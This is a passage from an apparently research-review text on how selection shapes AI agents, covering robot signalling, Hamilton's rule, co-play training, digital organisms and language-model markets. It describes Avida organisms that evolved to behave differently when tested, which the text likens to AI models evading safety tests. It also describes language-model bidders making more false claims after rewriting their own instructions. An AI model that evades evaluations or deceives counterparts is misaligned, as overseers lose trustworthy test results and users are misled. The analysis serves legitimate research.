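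Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and selection copied either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. The experimenters ran each of the four combinations 20 times, with 100 colonies and 500 generations per run. Control colonies evolved under the same rules with their blue lights disabled.

| | Selecting the best robots | Selecting the best colonies |
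|---|---|---|
| Clones | Useful signals | Useful signals |
| Unrelated robots | Misleading signals, and lower scores than without lights | Useful signals |

When the experimenters selected whole colonies of clones, robots in 12 of the 20 runs lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signalling at the food worked better, with an average score of about 260 compared with 197 for signalling at the poison. But no run switched codes in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response alone would send robots the wrong way. Selection can therefore keep a colony on an honest code that works less well than another.

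Unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs they were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots at first flashed at random, and since successful robots gathered at the food, there was more blue light there, so approaching it helped robots find food. Once most robots did this, a robot could reduce the crowd at the food by flashing somewhere else. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, which fits this explanation. "Deceptive" describes only the effect of these signals, since a network with 30 connections has no intention to mislead.

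### Why the robots never hid the food completely

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied unrelated robots under individual selection. They measured how well the robots' blue light revealed the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, then dropped sharply as robots that stayed dark near the food left more copies.

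However, it never reached zero. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. This is because hiding the food matters less as more robots do it. Suppose that a robot loses 10 points by lighting up near the food when its rivals follow blue light, but only half a point when they mostly ignore it. Selection against lighting up is then so weak that mutation restores the habit about as fast as selection removes it. A developer who inspected only a handful of these robots could easily misjudge the population.

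Mitri and colleagues also reduced the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, but the total information stayed about the same, because the robots had also become better at finding food and more of them gathered there.

In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) varied relatedness in five steps from 0 to 1, with 30 runs at each step. Relatedness here is the chance that a robot that sees a signal is a clone of the robot that sent it. To measure reliability, they divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked these by the amount of blue light, and recorded the share of time $w_q$ that the food lay in the quarter with rank $q$. The reliability index is

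$$R=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}},\qquad H=-\sum_{q=1}^{4} w_q\log w_q$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty about the food's direction and $H_{\max}=\log 4$. If the food lies in the brightest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, $R$ is about 0.32.

Signal reliability rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and so did foraging performance (0.64). When the robots could not see blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on performance, so the signals probably account for most of the difference. The amount of signalling did not reliably indicate its honesty. Populations that flashed more foraged worse if the robots were unrelated but much better if they were clones.

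### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a rule for when altruism spreads:

$$rb>c$$

Hamilton's rule predicts that altruism evolves when $rb > c$, where $c is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the receiver, and $r$ is their relatedness. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule with groups of eight simulated robots that pushed food items to a wall. One output of each robot's network determined whether it kept an item or shared it. A robot that kept an item got $c$ points. If it shared the item, it got nothing and the other seven split $b$ points equally.

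The researchers set relatedness by varying which robots in a group were clones. In a group with seven copies of one network and one copy of another, 42 of the 56 ordered pairs of robots are clones, so $r$ is 0.75. Robots could help only members of their own group, but competed with the whole population of 1,600 to leave copies.

Suppose $c=1$, $b=4$, and each robot collects one item. A robot that shares gives up 1 point. Each groupmate is its clone with probability $r$, and its clones share too, so it receives $4r$ more points on average than a robot that keeps its food. Sharing therefore brings a net gain of 1 point at $r=0.5$, no net gain at $r=0.25$, and a net loss of 1 point among unrelated robots.

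The experiment combined five levels of relatedness ($r$) with five cost-to-benefit ratios ($c/b$), and evolved 20 populations for each combination. Sharing became common whenever $r$ was above $c/b$ and rare whenever it was below. When the two were equal, robots shared about half their food on average, as they had at the start, but the populations differed widely, as expected from chance. Hamilton's original derivation assumes that mutations have small effects. His rule held in these networks even though more than 40% of moderate mutations changed foraging performance by over a quarter.

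The same example helps explain the light-signal results. If selection uses the group's average score, sharing one item raises that average by $(b-c)/8$, or 3/8 of a point, even when the robots are unrelated.

| Net advantage of sharing, with $c=1$ and $b=4$ | Selection on own score | Selection on group average |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated robots | −1 | +3/8 |
| Clones | +3 | +3 |

The only negative entry is for the combination in which misleading signals evolved. However, selecting whole groups is imprecise when their members differ, because it copies poor robots along with better ones. In Floreano and colleagues' control experiment, without blue lights, selecting colonies of unrelated robots produced the worst foragers.

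The outcome also depends on which robots compete with each other. Within a single group, a robot that keeps its item scores $c+b/7$ more than one that shares, or about 1.6 points here. If a developer ranked robots only against their groupmates, selection would favour keeping the item in every mixed group and would have no differences to act on in a group of clones.

Selection can produce agents that avoid helping. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, one experiment paired robots that had no memory, so they could not reward or punish a partner's past behaviour. Over ten runs with each kind of partner, the robots evolved to help often when paired with clones, but less than they would have by chance when paired with unrelated robots.

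### Evolved rewards for gradient learners

Selection can act on the rewards a gradient learner is trained on, as it did in Capture the Flag. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the field to clean a polluted water source, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby, and not at all once an area is bare.

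The population had 50 agents, which learned by policy gradient while PBT copied the more successful ones. Each agent's total reward was $r_i=r_i^E+u_i$, where $r_i^E$ came from the game and $u_i$ from a tiny "reward network". In the more successful version, the network's inputs were running totals of every player's recent rewards, updated by

$$e_j^t=0.975\,e_j^{t-1}+r_j^{E,t}$$

An apple therefore counted half as much after about 27 steps. Selection set the weights of the reward network, so an agent could evolve to find other players' apples rewarding.

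Suppose an agent gives up 10 apples by cleaning, which allows 40 more to grow, 8 for each of the five players. An agent that cleans alone loses 2 apples overall, while the other four gain 8 each. If all five clean, each gains 30. A reward network that makes an agent clean therefore leaves that agent worse off among selfish players, but makes every player much better off if they all have it.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of arranging this. The first, assortative matching, grouped agents that had recently been about equally cooperative. The second gave all five players in a game the same reward network and selected reward networks by the group's total score.

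| Matching | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Total score near 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent, selected on its own score | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | Same as random matching without a network |
| Assortative | One per agent, selected on its own score | Very high scores in both games |
| Random | One per game, selected on the group's score | About as high as with assortative matching |

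Assortative matching had no effect without reward networks, probably because gradient training on the apples each agent collected removed any tendency to clean before selection could spread it. Agents that shared a reward network cooperated, even though selection still copied policies according to each agent's own score. Their policies were unrelated, but the shared network determined what they all found rewarding.

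The two methods differ in how easy they would be to use elsewhere. Assortative matching depends on an accurate measure of cooperativeness. In Cleanup the experimenters counted the steps an agent spent cleaning, but in Harvest they ranked agents as more cooperative if they earned less than average, even though incompetent agents also earn less. The shared network avoids this problem but assumes that agents can see each other's rewards perfectly. The published error bars show variation between agents in a population, not between independent runs, so it is unclear how reliably either method's results would replicate.

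### Agents selected alone and tested together

Clones that perform well alone do not always work well as a group. Takata, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents*, evolved simulated agents one at a time to follow chemical trails, then tested groups of clones. Late in evolution the groups did worse, although single agents still performed well.

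According to an earlier version, *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization* (Takata, Maruyama and colleagues, 2024), the experimenters made 1,024 copies of the best agent every ten generations and put them in one arena, where each agent left a trail for the others. In a representative run, the amount of chemical the group collected peaked around generation 500, when most agents sat still in clusters. In later generations the clusters grew a little and began to move, and the group's score fell to about its level at generation 100.

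Both versions attribute the decline to weaker links between what agents sensed and how they moved. But in the 2024 version's data, these links were weakest around generation 500, when the group did best. Across ten runs, weaker links usually went with higher group scores in the later generations (average correlation −0.41).

Drift seems a better explanation, and the 2024 version also suggests it. Once single agents had mastered the task, many networks would score equally well, so selection would not favour the ones that also worked well in groups. The clones in the test had a relatedness of 1, but this could not help because group scores did not affect which agents left copies. A developer who trains an agent alone and then deploys thousands of copies takes a similar risk that they will work poorly together, whether the training uses selection or gradients.

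### Varied partners without culling

Cooperation can also fail when all the agents have the same goal. Two agents that meet in a narrow corridor can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. An agent trained by self-play settles on one side and always passes a copy of itself safely. But if half of such agents keep left and half keep right, two drawn at random collide about half the time.

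Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used Fictitious Co-Play, a method that varies an agent's partners but does not copy or cull any agents. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed, and kept an untrained, a half-skilled and a fully trained version of each. They then froze these 96 partners and used gradient training to teach a new agent to work with all of them. The partners followed different conventions because of their seeds, and differed in skill because they came from different stages of training.

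The task was a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver soup for a shared reward. The table shows average deliveries per game, over five training seeds, when the new agent played with partners it had never encountered.

| Partner | All three versions in the pool | Only fully trained agents in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
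| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Including earlier versions of the training partners helped much more than varying their network designs. When Strouse and colleagues varied the designs as well, scores did not improve. This suggests that the agents needed partners of differing skill, at least in this game.

In one test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup on average, and participants preferred that agent to every alternative, including one trained with a model of human play. It was also more flexible, using both cooking pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck.

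Strouse and colleagues also tested a population of 32 agents that learned together by playing in random pairs. It did worse than Fictitious Co-Play when paired with either people or unfamiliar agents. When everyone shares the same reward, agents that train together have an incentive to adopt the same conventions, so a large population can contain very little variety. Fictitious Co-Play avoids this by training the partners separately.

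### Varied environments and rotating teammates

Varying the training environment may also teach agents to cooperate with new partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), agents trained by self-play across many environments cooperated with new partners, including people, and in environments they had never seen. This is probably because arbitrary habits, such as always using the pot on the left, stop working when the layout keeps changing, while getting out of a partner's way remains useful. The result weakens the common view that self-play cannot prepare an agent for strangers. Agents may need variety in training, whether it comes from partners or environments.

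Another study, *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025), found little clear benefit from training with varied partners. LeRoy and Kolb trained simulated teams of two observers and two drones, where the observers help the drones find moving targets. In one method, independent PPO, each agent learned separately alongside the same teammates. The other method rotated each agent's teammates among policies trained by three algorithms. They then replaced one randomly chosen team member with an agent trained by a fourth algorithm.

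| Method | Usual teammates | With one unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 125 ± 142 | 129 ± 154 |
| Rotating teammates | 153 ± 157 | 175 ± 180 |

The figures are average rewards with standard deviations, which measure how much single games vary, not how uncertain the averages are. The large, overlapping standard deviations therefore do not establish LeRoy and Kolb's conclusion that the difference between the methods is not significant. With about 106 independent games per method, a gap of 45 points would pass the usual significance test. The gap could still have come from luck in training, and rotation also used three times as many training steps in total.

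The test may also have been too easy to reveal a problem. Neither method scored lower with the unfamiliar teammate than with its usual ones, so rotation had no loss to prevent. This task may depend less on arbitrary conventions than Overcooked does.

### Agents that infer how others behave

In these team tasks, all the agents share the goal of team success. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied self-interested agents instead. These agents were sequence models, which predict or act based on everything that has happened so far, and the researchers trained them by ordinary reinforcement learning with a varied set of co-players. After training, each agent could work out how its current co-player behaved and respond accordingly within a single episode, without any change to its parameters.

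A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why mixed co-players could reward this skill. With the usual payoffs and 20 rounds, an agent that always defects earns 20 against another defector and 24 against tit-for-tat. An agent that opens with cooperation and continues only if the co-player cooperates earns 19 against the defector and 60 against tit-for-tat. It loses 1 point in the first case and gains 36 in the second, so it earns more on average if more than one co-player in 37 plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect.

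Weis and colleagues found that such training leads to cooperation. They consider it scalable because, unlike earlier methods such as LOLA, it needs no built-in assumptions about how others learn. But an agent that infers its co-player's behaviour will not necessarily cooperate. The best response to a player that always cooperates is to always defect, which earns 100 points over 20 rounds, compared with 60 for cooperating. The outcome therefore probably depends on which co-players are in the mix and whether they can retaliate, much as extortion works against some opponents but fails in a population of extortioners.

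### Who benefits from cooperation

In the selection experiments, helpful behaviour spread when its benefits went to copies of whatever caused it. This can happen through relatedness, if clones share the benefits, and assortative matching has a similar effect among agents with no common ancestry. Measuring fitness by group works even among such agents, because helping makes the helper's own group more likely to leave copies. The copies that benefit can also be of a single component, such as a reward network, rather than of a whole agent.

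None of these conditions gives an agent a reason to treat outsiders well. Waibel and colleagues' robots could share only within their group, and Floreano and colleagues' colonies never met. Suppose a robot could gain 1 point for its group by destroying 4 points' worth of another group's food. Selection would favour this if the group were clones, or if selection acted on group averages, because the loss would fall entirely on competitors. The conditions that led these robots to help their own group could therefore also make them more harmful to other groups.

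Training with varied partners prepares agents for strangers more directly, but only for strangers who want what the reward measures. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked. Onion soup earns the most for the effort, so every partner in the training pool makes it. When a person who dislikes onions starts to make tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it by sticking to its own plan. The paper proposes adding partners with other preferences to the pool, including preferences that lower the score, but developers then have to anticipate what people might want.

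## Populations selected by survival alone

In the cooperation experiments, researchers chose a score and copied the agents that did well on it. Selection can also work without any score for the task the designer cares about. If agents copy themselves, or if a copy of a survivor replaces each agent that goes bankrupt, any trait that helps agents persist tends to spread, even if it is useless or harmful to the designer. Mutation can also push a population in one direction, which makes it harder to tell how much of a change selection caused.

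Selection requires survivors to pass something on, so deaths alone are not enough. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) let language-model agents starve when food ran short, but each game started afresh, so agents inherited nothing from earlier games.

### Parasites and test evasion

Some of the earliest examples come from digital organisms, which are self-copying programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects accounts from researchers who ran such systems.

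In 1990, Tom Ray built Tierra, a system in which programs were selected by survival alone. He gave the programs no task. Tierra deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Ray made copying unreliable so that offspring could differ from their parents. He expected to spend years adjusting the system, but complex behaviour appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

Some of the new programs were parasites. They had lost the code for copying themselves and ran a neighbour's copying code instead, which made them shorter and so quicker to copy. If copying takes one step per instruction, a parasite with 40 instructions can make two copies in the time a full program with 80 makes one. But parasites need neighbours with working copying code, so their advantage shrinks as they become common. Programs that resisted parasites also evolved, and so did "hyper-parasites", which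 took over a parasite's processor time to copy themselves.

Avida is a similar system in which organisms copy themselves faster if they perform certain computational tasks. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations while keeping them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system paused to measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

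Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the population now consisted of organisms that stopped copying when they received those inputs. These organisms passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

Ofria next used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main environment. This helped, but organisms then evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of appearing no faster than its parent in a test. If it passes, it still copies itself faster on average afterwards. Ofria then solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

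None of the organisms had to understand the test. Deleting the mutants that looked fast in the test left those that were fast only outside it. Developers run the same risk when they discard AI models that fail safety tests.

A trait can also persist because it is hard to separate from a useful one. In Aevol, another system of digital organisms, researchers let populations evolve to release a substance that helped their neighbours, then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations soon stopped, but some kept producing it every time the researchers repeated this second stage. The genes responsible often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that stopped production would usually have damaged the organism as well.

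### What anecdotes can establish

These accounts show that such things can happen. The Avida case also gives fairly good evidence of the cause, because the problem eased when Ofria changed the test inputs.

These stories don't show how often strange results occur, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing strange happened. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. The 90 stories could have come from 900 experiments, a rate of one in ten, or from 90,000, a rate of one in a thousand.

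Published papers have the opposite bias, because researchers usually close a loophole, run the experiment again and report only the final version. The collection also includes no matched group of gradient-trained agents, so it can't show that evolved systems exploit loopholes more often than other systems do.

### Foraging without a reward

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025), a more systematic study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents, each with its own small neural network. The agents live on a grid and need water, energy and "biomass", a material they must gather to reproduce. An agent with enough resources can produce a child, whose network is a copy of the parent's with random noise added to the parameters. The agents receive no reward and do not learn during their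 lives, so behaviour changes only through mutation and differences in which agents survive and reproduce.

One of the worlds is a beach, with water on one side and dry land on the other. In a typical run on a 256-by-256 grid, agents in the water multiplied quickly at first. Some wandered onto land, failed to find their way back and died there, leaving their biomass behind. This gradually moved biomass out of the water until the population could no longer sustain itself. The last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

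Other agents had a compass that showed which way they were facing. Their population also shrank at first, but after about 150,000 steps some began to travel inland, collect biomass and return to the water. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived for the full two million steps.

Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining and counted it whenever the biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak. Populations with a compass learned to mine in all four runs at each grid size of 256 by 256 or larger. Only one of four populations without a compass did so on the largest grid. Smaller worlds had more extinctions. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, explains in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), a Kempner Institute article, that something harmful early on is less likely to wipe out a larger population.

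The shape of the land also mattered. On an island or an isthmus, an agent can always reach water by walking straight east or west, and all eight populations with a compass learned to mine. Around a lake or a channel, no simple rule like this works, and three of eight populations died out.

In another experiment, agents could attack each other and eat what their victims were carrying. Agents that could see nearby squares attacked fairly rarely, but about 75% of their attacks killed. This high kill rate may mean that they evolved to hunt, but it is weak evidence on its own. Blind agents sometimes had high kill rates too, because they gathered in dense clusters where an attack was likely to hit another agent.

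The study gives good evidence that useful behaviour can evolve without a reward. Round trips between land and water appeared in run after run, which random noise in the networks would be unlikely to produce unless agents that made the trips left more offspring. But comparing agents with and without a compass tests the effect of a sensor, not of selection. A gradient-trained agent would need a reward, and what it learned could depend on whether the reward was for survival or for offspring.

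The extinctions show that selection for survival does not protect a population as a whole. Selection favoured individual agents that survived and reproduced well, but it did not stop them from using up what they all depended on.

### A market for arithmetic

The clearest experiment of this kind with language models is *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), without a calculator.

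Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for each wrong answer. The other charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that they wrote. The average profit per round was therefore

$$\text{accuracy market: } 100-500(1-p), \qquad \text{token market: } 100-T$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of answering correctly and $T$ is the number of tokens it writes. To avoid losing money, an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time in the accuracy market, or use no more than 100 tokens in the token market. At the start, agents were right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens. A typical agent would therefore have lost a little over 200 units per round in either market and gone bankrupt in the fifth.

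When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it. To create the new agent, they chose a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". Profit therefore affected both which agents survived and which ones the experimenters copied.

In a third, neutral condition, agents earned and paid nothing. In each round, rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced two randomly chosen agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, using the same ten sets of problems.

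| Average over ten runs | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding agents with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest family's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

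Each market changed the trait it selected on. But accuracy also collapsed in the token market, which neither rewarded nor punished it. Every run in the token market ended with lower accuracy and fewer tokens than any run in the accuracy market.

The agents could not have planned this, because nobody told them the payment rules or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory and received no feedback. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either. But the absence of planning does not distinguish selection from gradient training, which can also change an agent that has not been told what the reward is.

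### Why accuracy fell with token use

Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average token use and average accuracy was 0.82. This was because the experimenters had turned off the model's separate thinking mode, so agents that wrote out their working had more opportunity to calculate, while those that answered at once mostly had to guess. Prompts that discouraged writing saved money but also stopped agents from working through the problem.

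The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so it came from the model rather than from selection. Selection changed the correlated traits together, as the equation for correlated traits describes.

The prompts show the change. In the accuracy market, late prompts contained phrases such as "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

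The family trees suggest that selection was especially strong in the token market. Some families die out by chance, and in the neutral condition only 6.7 of the 20 founding agents, on average, had descendants at the end. The token market replaced agents at almost the same rate, but in eight of its ten runs the whole final population descended from a single founder.

Accuracy fell in runs with different founders, so the fall can't be a quirk of one founder's prompt. This pattern fits the prediction that a trait sharing a cause with success should change in the same direction in most runs.

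Selection probably hadn't finished by the last round. At 160 tokens per answer, the average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units per round, while the average agent in the accuracy market was earning 70. With more rounds, token use and accuracy might have fallen further.

The token market also included no check on whether answers were correct. A buyer who checked would stop paying an agent that was wrong 90% of the time, so the result applies mainly to work that nobody verifies. The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and Pilgrim and colleagues had adjusted some of the settings during a pilot.

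### The neutral condition and mutation bias

The neutral condition is needed to interpret these results, because accuracy rose by 29 percentage points there without selection. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but ten runs are too few to rule out a real effect. A likely cause is that a language model asked to vary a prompt tends to make it more elaborate, which leads to longer and more accurate answers. This is a mutation bias, a tendency for copies to differ from their parents in a particular direction, and it belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

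Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market but ended only 27 points above the neutral condition, so mutation bias might explain up to about half of the rise. The true share is probably smaller, because the accuracy market replaced agents less than half as often, leaving fewer opportunities for mutation. In the token market, selection worked against the bias, and accuracy ended 27 points below where it started and 57 points below the neutral condition. Comparing only the first and last rounds would have overstated the effect of selection in the accuracy market and understated it in the token market.

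Three of the four final results differed significantly from the neutral condition. The exception was token use in the accuracy market, where the difference between 443 and 383 tokens could easily be due to chance.

Other experiments without selection also find strong biases in how language models rewrite things. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models repeatedly change short programs that control a robot on a grid. They accepted every valid change for 300 steps, regardless of how well the program worked. To see whether the programs' structure changed, they ignored details such as whether the robot turned left or right.

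In 87% of the 150 chains in the main experiment, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures, whereas standard random mutation produced about 143 per chain. Many chains ended up alternating between a few programs. This happened without any selection, though a biologist who saw a population settle on one form like this might well suspect strong selection.

The bias depended heavily on the wording of the request, and also on the model. When Gurkan and colleagues asked for "a small mutation", 30 chains averaged 1.7 structures each, while a request for "exploratory modifications" produced 140. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one structure in a chain, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225. An experimenter therefore can't reuse another study's neutral baseline, because a different model or a slightly different request could cause different drift.

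Ordinary text also drifts when language models pass it along a chain. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found that small biases can build up until the texts approach stable end states. This tendency was stronger for toxicity than for length.

### Advice from survivors

The effect of selection is much harder to identify without a neutral condition. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had populations of 12 agents play a donor game. In each round, one member of a pair decides how much of its money to give away, and the other receives twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its own money. The same two agents never meet again, so an agent can't repay its partner directly, but it can see how its partner last treated someone else.

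After 12 rounds, the richer half of the population survived. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally became more generous, those of Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little overall, and those of GPT-4o became less generous. Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. In those two, the first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47% of its money, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three. Small differences at the start may matter a lot, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

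Giving agents the option to pay to punish others raised the final wealth of Claude populations but lowered that of Gemini populations, whose agents used punishment in 14% of encounters.

Selection is only one possible explanation for the growing generosity. Suppose survivors give away 50% of their money and new agents, after reading the survivors' advice, give 54%. New agents make up half of the next generation, so the average rises to 52% even if the experimenters pick the survivors at random. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less so. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule out this kind of mutation bias.

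In six generations of the best Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted, which is some sign of selection for generosity. This happened in only two generations of the best GPT-4o run. To measure the effect of selection, the experimenters could choose survivors at random but still present their strategies as the advice of the best performers. Any remaining change would come from how the model rewrites advice.

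The agents also knew that their goal was to gain as much as possible and that only the best half would survive, so they could reason about how to survive, unlike the agents in the arithmetic market. The experiment shows that populations built on different models can develop in opposite directions under the same rules, but not how much of that difference selection caused.

### Traits copied without change

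Another way to deal with mutation bias is to copy the trait exactly. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a prehistoric society of language-model agents that hunt, share food, fight and have children. Each agent had a fixed moral type, which its children inherited without mutation. Some agents cared only about themselves, some about their relatives, some about agents who returned their concern, and some about everyone.

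Across 20 runs in four settings, selfish agents did poorly, while agents that cared about everyone or about others who returned their concern had the most stable results. Children always had their parents' type, so changes in the mix of types must have come from differences in survival and reproduction rather than mutation, though chance also plays a part in small populations.

However, the rules put selfish agents at a disadvantage from the start. Children began with very little health and usually needed food from their parents, but Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as ones that have children and then give them no care. The researchers also prompted every agent to value survival and reproduction. Selection did favour some types over others, but partly because of how the researchers had defined them.

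### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Competition can also change agents without selection between them. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents bid for contracts. In one of the 50 scenarios, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can meet the budget but needs 21 days, while the other can finish in time but charges at least $6,500. The client sees only what the bidders say, so a bidder can gain by lying about its price or schedule. A separate model compared the bidders' statements with the facts.

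After a session, the agent learned whether it had won, reflected on why, and rewrote its own instructions once. The averages below are for six models whose instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Average over six models | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns with a false claim | 48% | 63% |

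Most sessions already included a false claim before rewriting, so the agents didn't learn to deceive from scratch. Rewriting made such claims more frequent. An "evolutionarily stable strategy" is one that rare alternatives cannot displace once a population has adopted it. Ying and colleagues apply the term to deception, but their experiment has no population in which to test this, because each agent revises itself and its success doesn't determine how many copies it leaves.

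Selection between agents therefore cannot have caused any of the increase in deception. The process is closer to single-agent training, with written reflections in place of a gradient. The increase is some evidence that competition can encourage deception even when no agents are copied or culled.

Even this needs a control, since an agent might make more false claims simply because rewriting its instructions made its sales pitch more elaborate. Giving some agents random results instead of their real ones would show how much of the change depended on learning what wins. The agents also knew they were trying to win, and the rewriting prompt asked them to maximise their utility, so the experiment tested deliberate strategy as well as feedback.

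In a smaller test with ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues told agents to compete without lying. Gemini 2.5 Pro then made false claims in about 40% of its turns, down from 82% without the advice, but its false claims per session rose from about 3.7 to more than five. It won every session, but these wins don't show that an honest bidder could succeed, because it was still making false claims.

### The missing gradient-trained agent

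None of these studies trains a single agent by gradient on the same task with the same payments. For the arithmetic market, this would be fairly easy with an open model. One version of the model would stay fixed while selection changed its prompts, as in the original experiment. Another would keep the same prompt while GRPO changed its parameters, with the profit from each answer as the reward. Each run of the market involved 500 answers, so the experimenters could compare the two versions after the same number of answers, and again after the same amount of computation.

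Accuracy would probably collapse under gradient training too. The token market rewards short answers whether or not they are right, and GRPO would make such answers more probable. In the conciseness experiment by Qiu and colleagues, where the reward also depended only on length, some GRPO runs ended in short strings of nonsense symbols. If the same thing happened here, the reward rule would be the main cause of the collapse, and selection would be only one way to produce it.

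Prompt selection and gradient training might differ more if a market charged for both errors and tokens. Selecting prompts can only bring out abilities that the fixed model already has, so it would mostly search for the best compromise between accuracy and token use. Gradient training can change those abilities. It might teach the model to calculate correctly in fewer tokens, which would weaken the correlation between accuracy and token use.

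A difference between these two versions wouldn't prove that copying and culling mattered, because one changes prompts and the other changes parameters. A third version could help, in which the same model rewrites a single agent's prompt and the agent keeps each new prompt only if it earns more than the current one. If that agent ended up like the population, the cause would be the payment rule and the use of prompts. If it didn't, the more likely cause would be keeping and copying many agents at once.

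## Selection among released AI models

Companies train language models by gradient descent. They also release some trained models and discard others, users stay with some and abandon others, and later models learn from the data and answers of earlier ones. These processes might work like the outer loop of population-based training, which selects between models while gradient descent trains each one. This is separate from the selection among motivations that Redwood Research describes within a single training run. Researchers have observed some selection between released models, but most of the literature consists of arguments about where it might lead.

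### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must vary, different variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness must be heritable, so that parents with many offspring tend to have offspring that also leave many. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) apply these conditions to AI.

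Released models clearly vary in size, speed, skill and manner.

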